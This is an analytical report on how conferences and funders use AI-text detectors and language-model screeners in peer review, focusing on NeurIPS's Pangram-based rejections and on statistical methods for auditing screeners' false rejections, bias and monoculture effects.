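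### Position papers at NeurIPS

NeurIPS gave its detector much more power over authors. In 2026, its position paper track, which publishes arguments about what the field should do, required authors to write the papers substantially themselves. They could use AI in the underlying research, but in the final text they could use it only for copy-editing or similar minor changes. The organisers then ran the detector, Pangram, on the submissions.

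Pangram divides a paper into passages and classifies each one separately. A paper's score is the share of passages that Pangram flags, so a score of 100% doesn't mean that a model wrote every word. The score depends heavily on the length of the passages, as NeurIPS found when it changed that length.

| Length of each passage | Papers scoring at least 50% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 to 350 words (default) | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
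| About 100 words | 62.3% | 12.7% | 2.2% |

With a cut-off of 90%, the default setting would flag about 415 of the 971 papers in this comparison, and the setting with shorter passages would flag about 123. Long passages can make a paper look more machine-written than it is, because a few machine-written sentences may be enough to flag a whole passage. Short passages make it easier to locate the machine-written text but give the detector less text to assess. When the organisers tested ten papers written by ChatGPT, all ten scored 100% with the default setting, but only seven reached 90% with the shorter passages.

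NeurIPS chose the shorter passages and rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, normally without appeal:

- 77 papers scored at least 90%.
- 79 papers scored at least 80%, and either an author had submitted several papers alone or one of the authors had another rejected paper.
- 22 papers scored at least 50%, and the authors had denied using AI or hadn't declared any use.

A further 123 papers scored between 80% and 90%. Their authors could avoid rejection if they provided evidence by 15 June, normally a version history showing that they had developed the content before using AI and had checked its edits afterwards. The organisers said they would consider equivalent evidence, but an author without earlier drafts would have found it hard to prove either point. NeurIPS doesn't seem to have published the outcomes.

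The best evidence for the detector comes from 159 papers accepted in 2022 by FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing. These papers predate ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or more. This makes it unlikely that most of the 178 rejected papers were human-written. But the result is also compatible with a false-positive rate of just under 2%, which would wrongly flag about 18 papers among 969 submissions.

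Separating permitted copy-editing from forbidden rewriting is harder. NeurIPS had GPT-5.5 edit or rewrite ten short passages in various ways, and Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits. But with only ten passages, the true rate at which Pangram flags any one kind of permitted edit could be as high as about one in four.

Pangram is less likely to wrongly flag a whole paper than a single passage, because it would have to misjudge many passages. If its errors on different passages were unrelated, it would almost never flag half the passages in a polished paper. As Saha and colleagues point out, however, an author's style might trigger the detector throughout a paper, and their short reviews can't be used to measure how often that happens.

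Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* reports complaints that the reasoning was circular. NeurIPS used Pangram to decide who had broken the rule and had no independent record to check most of Pangram's results against. This matters most for the 22 papers with lower scores. An author who had used no AI, but whose paper scored 55% by mistake, would have truthfully denied using it and been rejected for the denial, but an author with the same score who declared using AI for some copy-editing would have been safe.

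The rule for the 79 papers also has the problem with co-authors that ICML had. A paper that scored 85% could lose its right to appeal because one of its authors had another rejected paper.

### Writers of English as a second language

Many researchers use a model because English isn't their first language. About a third of those who told Kim and colleagues about their background hadn't spent three years at an institution that works mainly in English.

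Even a detector that treats all polished text alike could wrongly flag second-language reviewers more often than others. Suppose 80% of second-language reviewers polish their reviews with a model and 20% of other reviewers do. If the detector has a 3% false-positive rate for polished reviews and none for the rest, it would wrongly flag 2.4% of the first group and 0.6% of the second.

Translation carries a similar risk. Saha and colleagues couldn't find a public collection of reviews in other languages, so they translated English ones into German, Chinese and Japanese and back. With one pair of translation tools, Pangram labelled 1.1% of the reviews that had gone through Chinese as fully machine-written, and 4.5% with the same tools in the reverse order. Ordinary grammar correction seems safer. After the researchers accepted every suggestion from the writing tool Grammarly on 100 reviews,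 Pangram labelled none as fully machine-written and 11 as mixed.

These tests didn't measure how detectors treat unaided writing by second-language authors, because the translated reviews began as English text and the researchers didn't separate the human-written reviews by the writer's first language. A venue would need to test that before using a detector to impose penalties. Translation can also cause errors in reference checks. ICLR's system flagged real papers because authors had translated the titles into English, and people had to correct these mistakes.

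### Prose that one system rewards and another penalises

Model reviewers and detectors of AI-written text can give authors opposite incentives. Model reviewers in LLM-REVal scored polished papers higher, but extensive rewriting could get a paper rejected at the NeurIPS position track. If a venue used both a model reviewer and a detector, authors would have a reason to polish their papers as much as they could without being flagged, even though this would not improve the research.

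Authors whose own prose is least fluent are most exposed to this conflict, since they may gain most from a model's help. A venue can reduce the conflict by testing whether its model reviewer scores polished versions of the same paper higher, and by telling authors exactly which edits it allows.

Some reviewers have signed *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* and decline to review papers that seem predominantly machine-written, because they can't tell whether the authors stand behind the claims. They admit that the prose is imperfect evidence and don't think long-term solutions should depend heavily on detecting machine-written text. They also don't excuse reviewers who upload confidential manuscripts to an outside detector, which can break the same agreement as uploading them to a chatbot.

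### Disclosure and drafts

A venue can ask people to declare their use of models instead of inferring it from their prose. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to describe this use on the submission form and in a section of the paper. But declarations help only if someone acts on false ones. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, says that three journals recently sent him largely or substantially machine-written papers with missing or incomplete declarations. He told the editors, and none of them acted. He had judged the papers by reading them, so he could have been wrong about some, but the editors could at least have asked the authors.

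Doubts about enforcement seldom change what people want the rule to be. Kim and colleagues asked whether respondents would prefer a different policy if reviewers didn't fully comply, and only 29 of the 723 who answered said they would. Some of the 29 wanted a complete ban, arguing that any permitted use tends to expand, while others wanted to allow broad use, arguing that a ban the organisers can't enforce mainly restricts honest people. Many other respondents preferred to hold reviewers responsible for the quality of their reviews, or to provide an approved model that records how reviewers use it.

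ICLR now asks reviewers who polish their reviews with a language model to submit the unpolished draft too. Authors don't see the draft, but senior chairs can compare it with the final review. A substantial mismatch counts as misrepresentation and may lead ICLR to reject all the reviewer's papers, so co-authors are still at risk. The draft gives an accused reviewer better evidence to argue from than a detector's score, because both sides can point to criticisms that appear in only one of the two texts. But ICLR still has to trust that the reviewer wrote the draft.

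## How a model screener could be audited

An editor who wants a screener "aligned with our values" could mean that it should repeat the journal's past decisions, apply the journal's written criteria, or reach the verdict the editors would reach if they had plenty of time and didn't know who wrote the paper. An auditor has to choose one of these targets before testing, because a screener can do well on one and badly on another.

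### What the screener should agree with

Suppose a medical journal promises in its guidelines to judge trials on their methods, whatever the result, but its editors have rejected most trials that found no effect. The journal then receives a well-run trial showing that a common drug doesn't work. A screener that copies past decisions would remove it, while one that follows the written criteria would send it to review. The editors would probably agree with sending it to review if they thought about it. Later the journal receives a sixth well-run trial of the same drug, after five others have reached the same result. It also meets the written criteria, but the editors might reasonably reject it because it adds nothing, a reason that isn't in the guidelines.

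Past decisions are the easiest benchmark to use because the journal already has them, but they also preserve old biases. If an auditor counts agreement with them as accuracy, the screener scores higher for repeating a prejudice than for avoiding it. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues cite a warning that an algorithm that closely matches human reviewers may simply have copied their biases.

An audit that measures only a model's agreement with human reviewers can miss a preference for confident writing. One of the models tested in *Style over Substance?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with ICLR's human reviewers more closely (0.882 on the study's measure) than they agreed with each other (0.835). But it preferred the confident version of a paper to the cautious one seven times as often as the reverse.

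Later success isn't a neutral standard either. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on algorithms that support human decisions, points out that past decisions can influence the outcomes people use to judge them. A paper may collect citations partly because a famous journal published it, so its citations don't prove that the journal was right to choose it.

Written criteria work well for requirements an auditor can check one at a time, such as a registered trial or a stated sample size, but they don't settle what counts as "important". For the overall verdict, the best standard is the editors' considered judgement, though collecting it takes a lot of their time. A journal could take 200 old submissions, including some it desk-rejected, and hide the authors' names and the outcomes. Three editors would judge each paper separately, write down their reasons and then discuss the papers they disagreed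 on. Their agreement before the discussion roughly indicates how much agreement to expect from a screener.

*Funding by Algorithm* notes that staff in different roles can disagree about what a correct output is, and advises teams to agree on the goal and how to assess it before doing anything else. Otherwise a venue could wait for the results and then choose the definition of alignment that makes the screener look best.

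### Rejected work gets no further verdict

Nobody reviews the papers that a screener removes, so a venue can't see which of them were good. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) discusses this problem of "selective labels", in which past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. A court has the same problem with bail, because it can see whether a defendant fails to appear only if it released them.

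The problem also affects studies of screeners. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) compared a model's first-pass scores with the outcomes of peer review at a venue with public reviews. Of 19,814 submissions, it had to leave out 908 that the venue had desk-rejected and 5,188 that authors had withdrawn before review. The study can show how well the score works for papers that reached reviewers, but not for desk-rejected papers, the kind a screener is supposed to find.

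A venue can mistake missing evidence for success. According to the handbook, the sift at the "la Caixa" Foundation "self-evaluates" because each rejected proposal is a "win", since the classifiers flagged it and two experts confirmed the removal. Rejecting an excellent proposal would also count as a win if the classifiers and both experts misjudged it.

Statistical methods can fill in some of the missing outcomes, but only with extra assumptions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a model to predict the outcomes of rejected cases. These predictions are least reliable for unusual work if few accepted cases resemble it. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose that if experts would nearly always reject a certain kind of case, an analyst can treat those rejections as correct. That seems reasonable for incoherent manuscripts, but experts can also reject work consistently because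 they share a prejudice.

The people who made the past decisions may also have known things that the data don't record. An editor might have rejected a paper because of something in the cover letter, so an accepted paper with similar text is a poor guide to what reviewers would have said about the rejected one. In such cases, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reports that the data can only narrow certain measures of error to a range.

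Proposals that a screener nearly rejects provide some evidence of its accuracy. In 2023 the "la Caixa" Foundation still sent proposals to its experts if only one or two of its three classifiers had flagged them. Just one of these proposals reached the interviews, and it didn't win a grant. This suggests that the foundation could trust its classifiers to identify ordinary weak proposals, but all three might wrongly flag an unconventional one. To find out, somebody has to review a sample of the work that the screener rejects.

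### Before the screener affects decisions

An audit should start with a shadow run, in which the venue runs the screener on live submissions, hides the results from editors and reviewers, and compares them with the final decisions. The venue should fix the model, the prompt and the cut-off beforehand, because picking the cut-off afterwards can make the results look better than they are.

The "la Caixa" Foundation did a shadow run with 546 proposals, and one of the 86 that its sift would have removed won a grant. That is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from almost zero to about 6%, so a funder with few winners may need several rounds to get a useful estimate. Journals have a further problem because their editors still desk-reject papers during a shadow run, and those papers have no review outcome to compare with the model's verdict. A shadow run also can't show how editors will behave once they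 see the scores.

The next step is a planted-flaw test like SPECS, the benchmark the AAAI team built. SPECS didn't count false complaints, so an audit should also include unaltered papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* did this with 15 papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. A panel then decided which complaints were clearly false.

Excluding two open models, fewer than 9% of each system's complaints about the astrophysics papers were false. For the machine learning papers, the share was below 10% for six of the nine systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the other three. Across the leading systems combined, 30% of complaints about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of complaints about general issues. A screener shouldn't remove a paper because of a mathematical objection that nobody has checked.

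The percentage of complaints that are false can also mislead. When GPT-5.5 reviewed the machine learning papers with a more structured prompt, its false complaints fell from 12 to 9. Its total complaints fell faster, from 131 to 69, so the share that were false rose from 9% to 13%. An author would still have preferred the structured prompt, because it produced fewer false complaints per paper. Auditors should report both the number of false complaints per paper and the percentage of complaints that are false.

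An auditor has to check that the screener weighs flaws by severity as well as finding them. A fatal error should push a paper below the cut-off, but a mislabelled axis shouldn't. The auditor also has to test the system as the venue will use it. Alharbi compared an ordinary review prompt with one that told the model to look for errors, and compared papers supplied as text alone with papers that included their figures. If a venue uses an ordinary prompt and plain text, a good result with the error-finding prompt and figures is weak evidence of how the screener will perform there.

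The next step is a paired rewriting test. The auditor prepares two versions of each paper that differ only in wording or in a named detail, as *Style over Substance?* did with confident and cautious prose, and compares their scores. People should read some of the pairs to check that no claim has changed.

The number of pairs depends on the smallest effect that would matter and on how much the differences vary:

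pairs needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / effect²

SD is the standard deviation of the score difference between the two versions. The 1.96 is for a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 is for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. To detect an effect of 0.25 points when the SD is 1, an auditor needs 7.84 / 0.0625, or about 126 pairs. An effect of that size is worth looking for because LLM-REVal found that polishing part of a paper raised its score by about that much. If 126 pairs show no difference on average, the 95% interval is about ±0.17 points, which makes a 0.25-point effect unlikely.

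A standard deviation of 1 won't suit every model. *Style over Substance?* had models score the same papers repeatedly, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.48 for GPT-5.5 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The standard deviation of the difference between two single scores is √2 times as large, or 0.68 and 1.75. If this random variation were the only source of spread, an audit would need about 58 pairs for GPT-5.5 and 386 for Gemini. Averaging four runs of each version would reduce Gemini's number to about 97. The real numbers will be somewhat higher, because a change of wording affects some papers' scores more than others.

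An auditor should record decisions as well as scores. In the audit by Howell and colleagues, naming a less prestigious university slightly lowered the quality score but did not significantly change desk rejections. An equally small shift could change many decisions at a venue where many scores fall near the cut-off.

### A random sample of the rejections

Once the screener is in use, the most important test is to send a random sample of its rejections to full review. Suppose it screens out 3,000 papers in a year. The venue draws 300 of them at random, mixes them with the papers that passed, and sends them all to reviewers who don't know which is which. If the venue accepts six of the 300, the estimated rate of false rejection is 2%, or about 60 of the 3,000 papers.

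With only six such papers, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.7% to 4.3%, or roughly 22 to 129 papers. The table shows how the interval changes with sample size if the observed rate stays at 2%. The last column gives the highest plausible rate if the venue accepted none of the sampled papers.

| Papers sampled | Accepted | 95% interval | False rejections among 3,000 | Upper bound if none accepted |
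|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.1% to 10.6% | 2 to 319 | 6% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.2% to 7.0% | 7 to 211 | 3% |
| 300 | 6 | 0.7% to 4.3% | 22 to 129 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.2% to 3.1% | 37 to 92 | 0.3% |

The last column uses the rule that if a sample contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3 divided by the sample size. Even if a sample of 300 contains no errors, about 30 papers could therefore still have been lost.

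Whether 2% is acceptable depends on the venue's alternatives. If it normally accepts 20% of the papers it reviews, removing 3,000 at random would lose about 600 good ones, so a screener that loses 60 is clearly picking out weak papers. For a funder that supports only 3% of applications, a 2% rate would be barely better than a lottery. At three reviews per paper, a sample of 300 papers needs 900 reviews, a tenth of the 9,000 that the screener saves.

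The sample has to be hard to manipulate and judged blind. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, used a model to sort the literature and checked the model's rejections in a way a journal could copy. Its author drew random samples with fixed seeds, so that anyone with the same list could repeat the draw, and then judged the records in shuffled order without seeing the model's labels or explanations. The author did know why the records had been sampled, which a journal should try to hide from the people judging its sample.

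A venue can learn more from the same number of checks if it samples doubtful rejections more heavily. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026) used a model to screen papers for a literature review, then audited 150 of the 2,343 papers the model had rejected twice, sampling 90 high-confidence rejections and 60 medium-confidence ones. After the audit, the researchers accepted the high-confidence rejections without further checks, but nine of the 60 medium-confidence ones needed another look. A further screening of titles and abstracts found 26 more candidates, and the researchers kept 12 after reading the full papers. Judging a paper's merit is harder than deciding whether it is on topic, but a journal could divide its sample the same way, as long as it weights the results to represent all rejections.

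Full review is a noisy standard. At NeurIPS, one committee rejected about half of the papers that another accepted. A different set of reviewers might therefore have accepted only about three of the six papers in the example, along with some of the other 294. Auditors can use the sample to estimate a rate, but not to prove that the screener was wrong about any particular paper.

### Results by field, language and institution

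A screener can perform well on average but poorly for a particular group. The handbook describes how the Swiss National Science Foundation used text-matching software to suggest reviewers for proposals. The best version's suggestions matched staff choices 92% of the time in the life sciences and 88% in mathematics, natural sciences and technology, but only 68% in the social sciences and humanities. Researchers in those fields publish more books and write more often in languages other than English, so the databases contain less of their work. A screener trained mainly on English-language journal articles could have a similar weakness.

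An auditor can start with rejection rates, which can be calculated from all submissions without knowing which rejections were mistakes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* makes this point about acceptance rates for different groups. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues suggest checking, for example, whether women lead a larger share of the flagged proposals than of all proposals. The venue needs data on authors for this check, but it can withhold that data from the screener.

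An auditor can't tell from rejection rates alone whether a screener is biased, because submissions from different groups may differ in quality. The auditor also needs error rates for each group, and a sample of 300 can be too small to estimate them. Spread over ten fields, it leaves 30 papers in each, and a field with no false rejections among its 30 could still have a true rate of almost 10%. A venue could look for large gaps in rejection rates first and then take bigger samples where it finds them. It could also combine several years of results if the screener hasn't changed.

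Language is the hardest of these to study because few venues know which authors grew up speaking English. An author's country is a crude substitute, and a voluntary question on the submission form would be better. The paired rewriting test can show whether wording alone changes the score.

### Model updates and appeals

An audit applies to one version of a model with one prompt. When either changes, the venue should repeat the planted-flaw and paired rewriting tests before using the new version, and then start a new sample of rejections. The handbook recommends recording every update and every change to the settings or training data, so that staff can still interpret past decisions. It also warns that the submissions may change even if the model doesn't, for example when a tool built for biomedical proposals ends up assessing social science.

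The test papers also need replacing, because a newer model may have been trained on the old ones and the decisions on them. Alharbi chose papers submitted to ICLR in September 2025 because the training data of both models in the study ended before then. The training data of models released since then may extend past that date.

Appeals give authors a remedy and the auditor extra evidence. According to the handbook, European data protection law requires that anyone significantly affected by an automated decision be able to get human intervention, give their view, obtain an explanation and challenge the outcome. A useful appeal would go to an editor who hasn't seen the score. An editor who reads the machine's objections first may just repeat the original judgement.

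The share of appeals that succeed isn't the screener's error rate. If 100 of 3,000 rejected authors appeal and 20 win, the screener made at least 20 mistakes by the editors' own standard, but the other 2,900 authors might have had better or worse cases. Well-connected authors are probably more likely to appeal, and newcomers may assume that the rejection was deserved, so a venue that relied on appeals would mostly find the mistakes that affected confident authors.

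### The same test for human desk rejection

These error rates mean little without a human comparison. If a model wrongly rejects 2% of papers and the editors wrongly reject 4%, a journal would reject more good papers without the model than with it. If the editors' rate is 0.5%, the model is a poor replacement for them.

A journal should therefore draw a blind random sample of its editors' rejections and send those papers to review on the same terms. It should also give editors the planted flaws and the paired versions. No editor can see both versions of the same paper, so half the editors would have to read each version.

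Telling two low error rates apart takes many papers. To distinguish 2% from 4% with 80% power, a journal would need to sample about 1,140 rejections by the model and as many by the editors. It could review fewer papers by having an editor and the model screen the same submissions separately, then sending to review a random sample of the papers on which they disagree. Papers that both reject don't help show which is the better screener, but a smaller sample of them is still worth reviewing because an editor and a model can make the same mistakes.

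Editors may dislike being tested like this, and the test uses up reviewers' time on papers that an experienced colleague has already dismissed. But unless a journal tests its editors as well as the model, it can't tell which treats authors more fairly.

### One model at many venues

When one journal wrongly rejects a paper, the author can usually submit it to another. This helps less if both journals use the same screener. Suppose each of three journals wrongly rejects 20% of good papers of some unusual kind. If their mistakes are independent, all three reject only 0.8% of those papers (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they use the same model and it always gives a paper the same verdict, all three reject the same 20%. A journal that audits only its own decisions would find a 20% error rate in either case, so no journal could discover the problem alone.

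Economists and computer scientists call the use of the same model by many institutions algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes work by Kleinberg and Raghavan showing that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises their concern as "perfectly correlated" errors among institutions that use the same model. In peer review, the errors would be less than perfectly correlated because venues use different prompts and a model's output varies from run to run.

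Journals that use ScholarOne Manuscripts can all get the same Journal Fit score, which Silverchair says lets editors make desk-reject decisions in minutes. If the tool underrates a paper's novelty at one journal, it may well do so at the next.

Human review after screening may not be fully independent either. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) concludes that reviews of the same paper have become less independent in content as well as wording. The study used a language model to extract and match the criticisms, and it doesn't show that reviewers' use of models caused the change. But if reviewers consult a model similar to the screener, they are less likely to catch its mistakes.

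Monoculture is hard to measure. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that estimates of it can almost vanish depending on which models and items analysts include and how much agreement they would expect from independent judges. Two good editors would both reject an incoherent manuscript, so agreement on that paper is no cause for concern. For screeners, the natural comparison is how often human editors at the same journals agree about the same papers.

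For such a test, several venues would each have to run their screener on a common set of papers, with the authors' consent, and an outside team would count the good papers that every screener rejected. Funders could start with the Research on Research Institute, which published the handbook and already runs a platform with a legal framework for analysing confidential data from several funders. If the screeners shared many errors, venues could deliberately use different models, or send a random share of rejected papers to review every year.

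### Who should run the audit

An audit needs the venue's cooperation because the venue has the manuscripts and the decisions. But its staff may have spent a year building the screener, and a company that sells one has an interest in the result, so an outside team should draw the samples and analyse the data. The venue should handle confidentiality and organise the reviews.

A vendor's free trial can show editors what the reports look like, but it can't replace an audit because it is too small to establish that the tool is safe. Hum, for example, offers to run 50 of a journal's manuscripts through Alchemist Review and return scores and desk-reject recommendations. If the tool recommended rejecting 20 of them and the journal found that all 20 deserved it, the true rate of false rejection could still be as high as about 14%.

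An evaluation for the UK's Research Excellence Framework shows how an outside audit might work. The framework grades universities' research to help divide public funding, and its 2021 round involved more than 1,000 experts and 185,594 research outputs. Four UK funding bodies wanted to know whether software could help grade journal articles. According to the handbook, they chose a University of Wolverhampton team by open competition and gave it the experts' confidential provisional scores, which the team had to destroy after two months.

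The team compared 32 machine learning methods and discussed the best strategies with assessors. The most promising plan was to accept the computer's grade only when it was very likely to be right, but this would have saved little time. It also relied on journal citation rates, which would have given universities a bad incentive. The team advised against using the system in the next round, and the results were published. The funders had let outsiders test the system against confidential records and got a negative answer before anyone's funding depended on it. This wasn't an audit of a screener, since the articles had already appeared in journals, and the methods predate current language models.

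A published audit should give the number of submissions screened, removed, sampled and accepted on review, with uncertainty intervals, for each version of the model. It should also include the results for editors, the breakdown by group and the outcome of appeals. Venues needn't publish the manuscripts or the exact prompt, which authors might use to game the screener.

### What the handbook recommends

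*Funding by Algorithm* grew out of two years of discussions with 13 research funders. It treats a tool that screens proposals as a support for human decisions, and recommends that funders:

- discuss possible misuse and the effects on different groups and disciplines before building anything, and decide what would count as fair;
- audit the model regularly for bias and let human reviewers override it;
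- periodically assess a subset of cases without AI and compare the results;
- give staff a way to report errors as they notice them;
- set up a body to oversee all the organisation's uses of AI, and report to stakeholders on how well the systems work.

The periodic check without AI comes closest to a random sample of rejections. But the handbook illustrates it with staff sorting proposals by topic, and doesn't say how many rejected applications a funder should review. It also leaves each funder to decide when a system is "good enough". That is fair, since wrongly rejecting a proposal does more harm in some cases than in others, but a funder should at least choose its limit before it sees the results.

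The handbook is less consistent about using past decisions. It warns that a screener trained on them may favour conventional topics, but also says that records of scores and awards can "function directly" for training and evaluating systems that rank applications. A funder that followed only the second piece of advice would be measuring how closely the screener agrees with past decisions.

For live calls, the handbook suggests a randomised trial in which some applications go through the usual process and others through a partly automated one. The funder would compare the final awards and the time saved. This would measure time well but would be a weak way to find lost proposals. In a call with 700 applications and a 5% success rate, each half would produce about 17 winners. If the sift lost two of them, the funder couldn't distinguish that loss from chance. Reviewing a sample of the removed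 proposals would be more informative.

### Published audits so far

No journal or funder seems to have published an audit that sent a blind random sample of a live screener's rejections to full review. The "la Caixa" Foundation has come closest with its shadow run. It offers the trained models and summary statistics on request but can't release the proposals. The foundation's own staff and the companies that supplied the system wrote the account, so it isn't independent. MIT Solve checked 80 automatic decisions by a live tool, but its staff judged the applications themselves and didn't put them through the full competition.

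Journals have published less about screeners. MacRae, Sudra and Hamilton's *Rejection Rates for Manuscripts Uploaded to an Artificial Intelligence–Driven Precheck Tool* compared the initial rejection rates of papers submitted to the journal *Medicine* in 2021 and 2022, with and without use of the tool. Authors chose whether to use it, so any difference may arise because more careful authors did. The comparison also can't show whether the rejections were right. At *Organization Science*, Gartenberg and colleagues showed that a journal can open its confidential records to research and publish the results, though they weren't auditing a screener.

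CRANE, the British cybersecurity network, may soon have better data than any of them. It has promised to reassess every application, including the half that its AI tool rejected. It could then count the rejected applications that deserved funding rather than estimate the number from a sample. The assessors would need to work without knowing which applications the tool had rejected, and CRANE would have to publish the count.
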